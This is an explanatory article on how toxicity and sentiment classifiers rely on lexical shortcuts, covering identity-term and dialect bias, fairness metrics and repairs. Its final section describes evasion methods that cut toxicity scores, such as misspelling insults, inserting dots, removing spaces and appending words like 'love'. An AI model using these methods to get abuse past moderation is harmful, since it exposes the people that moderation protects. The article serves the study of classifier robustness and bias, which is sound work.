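# Lexical shortcuts in toxicity and sentiment classifiers

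## What toxicity and sentiment classifiers do

A text classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of text for some property. A toxicity classifier scores how likely readers are to judge a text rude, insulting or hateful. A sentiment classifier scores how positive or negative a text is. News sites and gaming platforms use toxicity classifiers to sort comments for their moderators, and AI developers have used both kinds in training language models.

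Toxicity and sentiment both depend on what a text means to a reader, but a classifier learns only from texts and the labels people gave them. A few words predict those labels fairly well, so a model can get most of its scores right while relying heavily on wording. This weakness may stay hidden until someone edits a text or tries to drive the score up or down.

### From a comment to a decision

*Behind the pipeline*, a chapter in the online course of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, follows the sentence "I hate this so much!" through a standard English sentiment classifier. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. "Hate" becomes 5223 and the exclamation mark 999. With a marker added at each end, the sentence becomes a list of eight numbers. A neural network turns these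 into vectors and combines them over several layers, so that each word's vector depends on the words around it. A small final layer then converts the result into two raw scores, 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive.

Only the gap between the two raw scores matters. Positive minus negative gives −7.52, which is the log-odds that the sentence is positive. If $p$ is the probability of a label, its log-odds $\ell$ and the way back to the probability are

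$$\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}.$$

Log-odds of −7.52 come out as a probability of about 0.05% that the sentence is positive, or 99.95% that it is negative.

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 to 88%, and log-odds of 8 to 99.97%. Going from 2 to 8 adds only 12 percentage points of probability, but it raises the odds from about 7 to 1 to almost 3,000 to 1. Two texts that both look "certainly positive" can therefore have very different log-odds. This difference matters little to a moderator but a lot in a training procedure designed to raise the score, because log-odds have no upper limit and can keep rising long after the probability has almost stopped changing.

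The last step is to apply a threshold. The sentiment classifier returns the more likely label, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. For toxicity, moderators choose the threshold. In Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for commenting software that news sites use, the default is 0.8. If a draft comment scores above that, the software warns the commenter and lets them rewrite it. If the new version also scores above 0.8, the software withholds it until a moderator reviews it.

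A harmless comment that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a toxic comment that scores below it is a false negative. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. When a harmless comment scores higher than a toxic one, no threshold classifies both correctly. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is what random scoring would achieve.

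### Where the labels come from

Toxicity labels mostly come from paid crowd workers who read online comments. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected ratings for 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, asking at least ten workers per comment whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. A majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9% of randomly sampled comments. To get enough examples, the researchers added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. The rate among these was 16.9%, so the training data had a much higher share of attacks than the site did.

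The raters also disagreed a good deal, with agreement of 0.45 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Wulczyn and colleagues tried labeling each comment with the fraction of raters who called it an attack, so a comment that seven of ten raters called an attack got a label of 0.7 instead of "yes". The score from a classifier trained on these fractions estimates the share of people who would call a comment an attack, whereas the score from one trained on majority votes estimates the probability that most people would. The fractions worked better even for predicting the majority's verdict, with an AUC of 0.966 for the best model, compared with 0.959 using majority votes.

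A second large collection, Civil Comments, holds about two million comments. They came from independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Up to ten people rated most of the comments. For about 450,000, annotators also recorded which social groups the comment mentioned, so researchers can check a classifier's errors for each group.

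Sentiment labels are easier to collect, because people who review products usually also give a star rating. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a sentiment classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon reviews. Film reviews are the other common source. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, split 11,855 sentences from reviews into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. They wanted phrase ratings because classifiers that ignore word order could do well on long documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome", but made mistakes on single sentences where a "not" changed the meaning. The classifier in the Hugging Face example was trained on a two-label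 version of this data.

Toxicity and sentiment labels don't include reasons. A rater who marks a comment as toxic doesn't say which words led to that decision, or whether the same words would be acceptable in another sentence. The classifier has to infer this from which words appear with which labels.

### Perspective and Detoxify

Much of the research on toxicity classifiers concerns Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw released it on 23 February 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?* (2017). A website sends Perspective a comment and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Under the definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. The service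 also returns separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, and covers 18 languages. Jigsaw (2021) reported that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak in early 2021. The New York Times used the scores to decide which comments its moderators should review first, and the gaming platform FACEIT used them to issue warnings and bans. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman says in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that developers of language models later used Perspective to filter training data and grade outputs.

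The meaning of a Perspective score is less clear than its definition suggests. The service's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, unlike any real comment section, so a score of 0.7 does not correspond to a 70% share of anything. They also found that the instructions to raters were looser than the public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Raters could apply the label for either reason alone. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to know how toxic a forum is. They matter less in experiments that compare two versions of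 one sentence, because those experiments rely on the size and direction of the change in score.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and cites falling demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets, but after that date nobody will be able to change a word in a snippet and get a new score from Perspective.

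Hartmann and colleagues call Detoxify the most used open alternative. Unitary, a company, released it in 2020 as three downloadable models. According to the model card for *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, each model was trained on data from one of three public competitions that Jigsaw ran between 2018 and 2020, in which up to ten people had rated each comment from "not toxic" to "very toxic". Anyone can run Detoxify on their own machine, inspect its internals and repeat an old experiment on the same version. But its labels also come from Jigsaw, so it is not an independent check on what counts as toxic.

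### Why a good test result does not rule out shortcuts

Unitary's own *How well can we detoxify comments online?* contains one of the plainest examples of the problem. The sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a toxicity score of 99.70%, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". The log-odds fall from about 5.8 to −7.6, so including one adjective that describes an essay multiplies the odds of toxicity by more than half a million.

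"Stupid" is a reasonable clue to toxicity because in a comment section it is often aimed at a person, and a classifier that ignored it would be worse. It becomes a lexical shortcut when it moves the score because it went with the toxic label in training, whatever the sentence means. Detoxify can also give a high score to a sentence with no rude words. Unitary reports a score of 91.41% for "Women are not as smart as men". Assessing any classifier's use of lexical shortcuts therefore requires measuring how much of the score depends on words like "stupid", and in which texts.

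Shortcuts arise because training rewards whatever predicts the labels. Borkan and colleagues write that machine-learning systems will often learn "the simplest associations that can predict the labels" unless something prevents it. The standard check on a finished classifier is to score held-out data, which are labelled examples set aside before training. This catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but it is a poor check for shortcuts. The held-out comments come from the same sites and raters as the training comments, so a word that went with toxicity in the training data also goes with it in the test data.

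A shortcut can make a classifier only slightly less accurate overall. Suppose a test set has 100,000 comments, 1,000 of them contain "stupid", and 950 of those are toxic. A classifier that labels every comment containing the word as toxic is right about 95% of those comments, and its 50 mistakes lower its overall accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. Accuracy is even less informative when one label is rare. On the random sample of Wikipedia comments, a program that never flagged anything would have been about 99% accurate.

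High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on comments about particular groups. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) compares classifiers on Civil Comments, both overall and on comments that mention particular groups, such as Muslims or women. An older model, DistilBERT, was right 92.2% of the time overall but only 56.0% of the time on the group where it did worst. Jigsaw's newer model reached 94.2% overall and 82.6% on its worst group. The two models therefore differed by only two points overall but by almost 27 on their worst groups. Low accuracy on one group does not prove that a particular word causes the errors, since comments about that group may be harder to judge.

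### Editing a text and searching for one

Researchers expose shortcuts in two ways. One is perturbation, which means making a small edit to a text, such as deleting "stupid" from the sentence about the essay, and checking how the score changes. Researchers need to know how the edit affects the meaning. If a misspelling leaves the meaning unchanged, the score should stay the same, and if an added "not" reverses the meaning, the score should change. Because the edited texts stay close to what people write, a researcher can make the same edit to thousands of comments and report how often the classifier fails. The limitation is that someone has to think of the edit first.

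Optimization can find weaknesses in a classifier that nobody suspected, because it doesn't require a guess about what they are. A program searches for the text that the classifier scores highest or lowest, and people then examine what it found. Some searches look for a short string that shifts the score of almost any text it is added to, while others train a language model to produce high-scoring text. The search tends to end in off-distribution text, which is unlike anything the classifier was trained on, so no human labels constrained its score. If a search finds gibberish that a sentiment classifier rates as 99.9% positive, then a high score does not guarantee a positive text. However, the gibberish is weak evidence about how often the classifier errs on ordinary reviews.

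The most powerful form of optimization in this field is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an output and receives a numerical score for it, called the reward. Training then adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In one experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the policy was a language model that continued a passage from a book by 24 tokens. The reward was the log-odds, from their Amazon classifier, that the resulting text was a positive review, minus a KL penalty for diverging from the original language model. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than $10^{112}$ possible continuations of that length. The classifier can score all of them, although people had labelled none.

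## How identity terms and dialect come to count as toxic

Early toxicity classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave a high toxicity score to the harmless sentence "I am a gay man." In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) traced the problem to how often identity terms, or words naming a social group, appeared in toxic comments. They counted 51 of these terms in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

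### From word counts to a score

Bayes' rule turns these frequencies into the chance that a comment is toxic, given that it contains the word:

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay}\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

The 9.6% is the toxic share of the 31,866 comments that Dixon and colleagues held out for testing, and the calculation assumes about the same share in the training comments. Therefore, 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.4% of those without it. In log-odds, that is a rise from −2.3 to 0.3. A classifier that only adds up a weight for each word, and has no other information, minimizes its training error by giving "gay" a weight of about 2.6, which multiplies the odds of toxicity by 13.

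The same calculation gives very different results for other terms. The figures for the rarer terms are rough, because "lesbian" appeared in only about 50 comments and "heterosexual" in about 40.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
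| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| Muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

"Gay" really did predict toxicity on these pages, but it was harmless in 42% of the comments that contained it. Dixon and colleagues used neural networks that can take context into account, so in principle the networks could have learned that "gay" is innocuous after "I am a". But the frequencies imply that only about 270 of the almost 128,000 training comments were harmless and contained the word, so failing to learn the distinction adds very little to a network's training loss. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a brief harmless sentence containing "gay" had two features associated with toxicity.

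### When a correlation counts as spurious

A word that appears only a few times may go with a label by chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistic to separate chance from a real association. If a word occurs $n$ times, and a fraction $\hat p$ of those occurrences carry a certain label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the fraction to expect if the word had nothing to do with the label. The result is the number of standard errors between the word's label rate and $p_0$.

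Gardner and colleagues set $p_0$ by assuming an even split between the labels, which gives one half for two labels. Most comments in toxicity data are harmless, so by that standard almost every common word would look suspicious. The overall toxic rate of 9.6% is a more sensible choice here. With that baseline, "gay" appears in about 640 comments and has a $z$ of about 41, which rules out chance. "Lesbian" appears in about 50 comments and has a $z$ of only 3.5. Much of that difference is due to the number of comments, because $z$ grows with the square root of $n$.

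Collecting more data from the same source doesn't weaken the link between a word and a label. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collection process as one that starts with balanced text and discards a fraction $r$ of the examples in which a word appears with one of the two labels. Of the remaining examples containing the word, a fraction $1/(2-r)$ have the other label. If the process discards half of the harmless examples containing a word, two thirds of those that remain are toxic. Quadrupling the data doesn't change this proportion, but it doubles $z$, the test statistic for the proportion's deviation from one half.

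Gardner and colleagues take a radical view of which correlations a classifier should ignore. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. On this view, even "amazing" should carry no information about sentiment by itself, because it also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences. This seems a reasonable standard for deciding whether a machine understands language, but it is too strict for a moderation tool, since slurs are useful clues to toxicity. Identity terms are an easier case. Nobody at Jigsaw meant a comment to score higher for mentioning gay people, so the correlation is unwanted even if it makes the classifier slightly more accurate on Wikipedia.

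Weak correlations also affect classifiers. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each of the three labels, they compared the 50 words most associated with it in the training data with the 50 least associated. The first group, which included bland words such as "for", "to" and "there", raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the second did. A different model, trained on a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, showed a gap of only 2 points. Isolated words are unusual inputs, so the experiment may overstate how much such words matter in a full sentence.

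### Adding harmless examples

The obvious repair is to train the classifier on more harmless text containing the affected words. At the frequencies above, bringing the toxic rate for "gay" down to the average would take about 3,200 more harmless comments. Wikipedia's discussion pages didn't have nearly that many, so Dixon and colleagues took text from Wikipedia's articles and assumed it was non-toxic. They checked 1,000 of these passages and found that 99.5% were non-toxic. They added 4,620 passages, chosen so that each affected term had roughly the average toxic rate in both short and long texts.

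To test the repair, they wrote templates and put each identity term into them. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the term, and "[term] people are gross and universally terrible" is always toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. If the classifier treats all terms alike, its false positive rate on the sentences containing a term $t$, written $\mathrm{FPR}_t$, should equal its rate on all the sentences. Dixon and colleagues added up the gaps:

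$$\text{false positive equality difference} = \sum_{t} \left|\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t\right|$$

They did the same for false negatives. Both measures depend on a threshold, and they chose the one at which the two error rates were equal on ordinary comments. They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages added, to check whether extra text of any kind would help. They trained each of the three models ten times.

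| Model | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences | False positive difference | False negative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| Random passages added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| Balancing passages added | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

The balancing passages reduced the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy, while the random passages did not help. Before balancing, these differences summed to 74 across 51 terms. No single difference can exceed 1, so the sum must cover more than one training run, presumably all ten. In that case, the average difference fell from about 15 percentage points to 10.

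That leaves most of the problem in place, even on a favorable test. The template sentences are very simple, and their identity terms come from the same hand-made list that guided the repair. The repair would not help groups missing from that list.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site deletes high-scoring comments, an inflated score for "gay" makes it harder to discuss anything involving gay people. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, harmless comments with the word may appear sooner than others.

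### Measuring which comments end up in the wrong order

The equality differences change with the threshold. Dixon and colleagues also tried a measure without one, but Borkan and colleagues, a team that included several of the same people, report that it becomes unreliable when some groups attract more toxic comments than others. They replaced it with three AUCs for each group. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to eight comments:

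| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions gay people | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Does not mention gay people | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.80 |

Both toxic comments that mention gay people score higher than both harmless ones that do, so the subgroup AUC is a perfect 1. The problem appears only when these comments are compared with the others. The harmless comment at 0.75 scores higher than the unrelated toxic comment at 0.70. There are four ways to pair a harmless comment about gay people with a toxic comment about something else, and the toxic comment scores higher in three of them, so the AUC for this comparison is 0.75. Borkan and colleagues call this the BPSN AUC, for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means toxic. A low value is a sign of false positives for the group. The BNSP AUC, which is 1 here, compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless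 comments that don't, and a low value is a sign of missed abuse.

Perspective's first version had this pattern. On the template sentences, its subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98 and its BPSN AUC was 0.43. Random scoring would get 0.5, so a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. Jigsaw later retrained Perspective with balancing text, and by the sixth version the BPSN AUC had risen from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". The retraining narrowed the gap in scores but didn't close it, and harmless sentences with "gay" still outscored harmless sentences about other groups about 97% of the time, compared with 98% before.

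Real comments from news sites were a harder test. Of the 10,997 that mentioned homosexuality, 28% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The sixth version did better than the first on comments under 100 characters, where the original imbalance had been largest and Jigsaw had added the most text, but the two versions differed little over comments of all lengths. Scores for comments mentioning Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no text, did not improve even among short comments. This is fairly good evidence that the added text caused the improvement and that the benefit did not spread to other groups.

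Another way to repair the data is to edit existing examples. Gardner and colleagues calculate that, under strong simplifying assumptions, such edits remove a word's correlation with the label only if they change the label about half the time. In edited film reviews where every edit had reversed the sentiment, they found word correlations as strong as in the originals. A word left in place by such an edit then appears with the opposite label. In an edited set of yes-or-no questions, where a typical word appeared with a changed label 43% of the time, nearly all the correlations disappeared.

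Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, they fine-tuned two language models on a small set of Jigsaw comments that mentioned gender. Alongside ordinary training, they rewarded a model for predicting the right label after an instruction describing the proper way to judge, and penalized it for predicting that label after an instruction describing a misleading shortcut. Macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives the toxic and harmless classes equal weight, rose from 0.76 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.71 to 0.82 for the other. Adding only the proper instruction to each training example gave no improvement. These are large gains, but the original models' main weakness was on toxic comments, and Gao and colleagues don't report how often a harmless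 comment scored too high because it named a group. The results therefore don't show whether the method weakened the shortcut or made better classifiers that still use it.

### Dialect as a shortcut

A classifier can also penalize a group's dialect even when the text contains no identity term. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not exclusive to them. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand the two as equally harmless.

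Sap and colleagues checked whether the training data had the same slant, using two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. Tweets don't come with their author's dialect, so they used an existing model that estimates it from vocabulary. The estimated probability of African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one. They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection marked 46% of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of harmless tweets in what the dialect model calls White-aligned English. The one trained on the larger collection marked 26% of harmless tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% in White-aligned English.

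In the smaller collection, the classifier was nonetheless more accurate overall on African American English (94% against 88%), presumably because so many of those tweets were labeled "offensive" that guessing that label was usually right. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for the dialect's speakers.

A few swear words don't explain the pattern. For each word in turn, Sap and colleagues removed every tweet containing it and recalculated the correlations, nearly all of which held up. The exception was the "hateful" label in the larger collection, whose correlation with dialect fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing one reclaimed slur, which some Black speakers use without hostility.

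The way researchers gathered the tweets probably strengthened the link between dialect and toxicity. The smaller collection came from searching Twitter for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and 77% of its tweets were labelled "offensive". Perspective's scores had correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 with African American English in the two labelled collections, but only about 0.05 in random samples from two much broader sets of tweets. On the broader sets, however, the classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained still gave tweets by self-identified African American users about 1.5 times as high a probability of being offensive as tweets by White users. Sap and colleagues treat this as bias because they assume, without testing it, that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average.

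Sap and colleagues also tested whether raters judge a tweet differently when they are shown its dialect or its author's likely race. They asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers who saw only the tweet said it could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. This fell to 33.1% with the dialect shown and 30.1% with the race shown. The share of answers in which workers said they were personally offended fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the race shown, while the smaller drop with the dialect shown was not statistically significant.

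So the label depends partly on what the rater knows about the speaker, and a classifier given only the text can't recover that. The experiment doesn't show that the lower figures are correct, though. The instructions told workers that certain words are harmless in African American English, so some may have followed the hint without changing their minds. Sap and colleagues add that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unknown how much of the bias doing so would remove.

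Drag queens often trade insults as friendly banter, which linguists call mock impoliteness and describe as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, used Perspective to score tweets from prominent American drag queens. A significant number of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Perspective measures rudeness, and white nationalists can write politely, so anyone using the score to decide which accounts do more harm could get the order backwards.

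### Names and groups in sentiment scores

Sentiment classifiers pick up associations with people in much the same way. In the largest test, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran template sentences through 219 systems that research teams had entered in a competition. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, write that the test found numerous gender and racial biases. One team's mistake can't explain this result, because so many of the systems were built independently.

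Names of individuals also affect both kinds of score. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives the example of "I hate", followed by the name of a pop star:

| Name in the sentence | Toxicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Timberlake | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Katy Perry | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Taylor Swift | 0.74 | −0.40 |
| Rihanna | 0.69 | −0.60 |

A site with a moderation threshold of 0.8 would block the sentence about Timberlake but allow the same sentence about Rihanna. The sentiment model, however, gives its most negative score to the Rihanna sentence, which the toxicity model rates the least toxic of the four. The two models therefore have different associations with the names, probably from their training text. Four sentences can't show how common such shifts are, but swapping names needs no labelled data, so the test is easy to repeat on a larger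 scale.

Disability terms are harder to study in real comments because they are rare. Borkan and colleagues let raters mark four kinds of disability but reported results only for groups with more than 100 short comments, which included just one of the four, psychiatric or mental illness. Template sentences are a more practical test for words such as "deaf", "blind" and "paralyzed", which were all on Dixon and colleagues' list.

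### Data, annotators or model

These biases could come from the comments researchers collected, the people who labelled them, or the way a model learns. Each experiment above changes one of these, and all three seem to matter.

Dixon and colleagues removed 29% of the false positive differences by changing only the data, so the data were responsible for at least that much. Sap and colleagues changed what annotators knew when labeling the same tweets, and the labels shifted by around 10 percentage points. They report that in preliminary tests the dialect bias appeared whichever kind of classifier they trained, so it is hard to attribute to a particular design.

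A classifier can learn to associate identity terms with toxicity even from perfect labels. If every annotator had judged every Wikipedia comment correctly, the toxic comments would still have contained "gay" much more often than the harmless ones, and using the word would still have helped a model minimize its error. Perfect labels would help more with dialect, where the label itself is often disputed. For identity terms, the classifier needs either enough harmless examples containing them or some other training pressure to use the rest of the sentence.

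To find out why a particular classifier treats identity terms or dialect as toxic, a researcher has to be able to relabel or rebalance its training comments, retrain it and compare the results. Outsiders could never do this with Perspective. Jigsaw was unusually open in some ways, publishing the "I am a gay man" failure itself and then running a public competition on the problem. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, it did not document who its annotators were, where all of the training text came from or how the labelling worked in practice. It also retrained the model without giving users fixed versions or a record of changes, so a difference in scores between two studies could reflect a change in the model.

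Outside researchers could therefore measure a disparity but not explain it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. The cause might be too few Hindi examples, annotators who judged those examples differently, or a model that learned less from them. With dialect, researchers are similarly unsure who the annotators were, what instructions they had and which texts they saw. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines when Perspective closes.

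## Misspellings, spacing and added words that lower the score

A classifier that relies on particular words can also miss abuse. If most of a comment's toxicity score comes from the word "idiot", misspelling that word can remove most of the score, although readers can still recognize the insult. Adding friendly words can also lower the score.

### How one letter changes the input

In a classifier that only adds up a weight for each word, the log-odds of toxicity for a comment with the words $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are

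$$\ell = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)$$

where $w(x_i)$ is a word's weight and $b$ is a constant. Suppose that $b$ is −2.3, "idiot" has a weight of 4, and the other words in "You're an idiot" have weights of 0. The log-odds are then 1.7, which is a toxicity of 85%. "Idiiot" isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer replaces it with a catch-all token for unknown words. If this token has a weight of 0, toxicity falls to 9%. Leaving the insult alone and adding a word with a weight of −2, perhaps "love", lowers it to 43%.

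The unknown token gets its weight from training, like any other token. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested whether hate-speech classifiers could tell hateful tweets from merely offensive ones. One classifier seemed much better because it correctly labeled 89% of the offensive tweets as not hateful, compared with 23% to 40% for the others. Its high score came from its small vocabulary. On average, more than 40% of the words in these tweets were unknown to it, and it had learned to associate the unknown token with non-hateful text.

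Most newer classifiers use subword tokenizers, which split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces. "Idiiot" might become "id", "ii" and "ot". These pieces also occur in harmless words, so none of them carries the weight that the classifier learned for "idiot". A neural network can learn that these three pieces in a row are an insult, but only from enough examples of that spelling or similar ones.

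A character-level classifier like the one Wulczyn and colleagues built for Wikipedia comments gives a weight to each sequence of one to five characters instead of using a word list. "Idiot" contains ten sequences of two to five letters, and six of them, including "idi" and "iot", also appear in "idiiot". The misspelling may lower the score, but much of the evidence remains.

### Early tests of Perspective

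In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested Perspective on 24 February 2017, the day after Jigsaw released it. They took nine phrases from its demonstration website and edited the insulting words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or inserting dots or spaces. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the edited ones between 2% and 20%.

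Most of these edits soon stopped working. Gröndahl and colleagues tried all nine again in 2018, and Ye, Le and Lee tried two again in 2022 (*NoisyHate*, 2023).

| Edit | Original phrase, 2017 | Edited phrase, 2017 | Edited phrase, 2018 | Edited phrase, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot → idiiot | 84% | 20% | 94% | 88% |
| stupid → stuipd | 89% | 17% | 82% | not tested |
| moron → mo.ron | 80% | 13% | 64% | 86% |
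| stupid → st.upid | 86% | 2% | 38% | not tested |

Kahu and Ahuja's *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) also reports high scores for the edited phrases, though the dates of its references suggest they ran the test around 2019.

Hosseini and colleagues found that an edit that lowered one phrase's score was likely to lower the scores of other phrases containing the same word. The tokenizer explains this, since it usually converts an altered word into the same tokens wherever the word appears. Most misspelled and random words scored 34%, as if Perspective had a single default score for words it didn't recognize. But random misspellings of the insults worked less well than chosen ones, so the classifier must have recognized some misspelled insults.

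Nine phrases with hand-picked edits show that a misspelling can defeat a classifier, but not how often it will. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) tested a larger set of 24 comments from the same website, with 1,000 random alterations of each. By then, nearly all the original comments scored close to 100%. With lighter alterations, the average score was below 50% for 18 of the 24 comments. With heavier alterations, it was below 50% for 22, though some of the altered comments are also hard for people to read.

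### Removing spaces and adding "love"

Gröndahl and colleagues compared several kinds of edit on seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers. Two were Wulczyn and colleagues' character-level classifiers, trained on Wikipedia comments, and the other five were word-level classifiers trained on tweets. A program altered only the hateful texts in each test set. The results below are F1 scores for the hateful class, which range from 0 (no hateful texts found) to 1 (perfect).

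| Classifier | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Spaces removed | Common words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, weights added up | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Characters, neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Words, weights added up | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Words, first neural network | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Words, second neural network, trained on three datasets | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.23 to 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

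Removing the spaces turns a comment into one unknown word, which leaves a word-level classifier with almost nothing to score. A character-level classifier loses only the sequences that include a space. When Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces and added the word "love", the word-level classifiers' F1 scores fell to 0.01 or less, because the only word they could recognize was a friendly one. The character-level classifiers' scores fell to 0.52 and 0.55. On Hosseini and colleagues' nine phrases, the same edit cut Perspective's scores from at least 88% to at most 37%. The original misspellings were less effective against the 2018 version of Perspective, which gave seven of the nine more than 60%.

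Comparing the character-level classifiers with the word-level ones isn't entirely fair, because the two groups learned from different data, and training data clearly affected the results. With common words added, the second neural network had an F1 of 0.64 when trained on one set of tweets and 0.18 when trained on another. The failure on text without spaces is easier to attribute to the word-level design, since all five word-level classifiers fell to almost zero.

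Adding common words lowered the character-level classifiers' scores at least as much as any other edit. Gröndahl and colleagues added between 10 and 50 ordinary words to the end of each hateful text and left every spelling intact, so reading characters didn't help. The added words lower the score because a classifier bases its score on the whole text, even though an insult is still an insult however much pleasant text follows it. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest looking only for hateful material and ignoring the rest, perhaps by going back to keyword lists. That would stop added words from diluting the score, but a keyword list is itself a set of lexical shortcuts.

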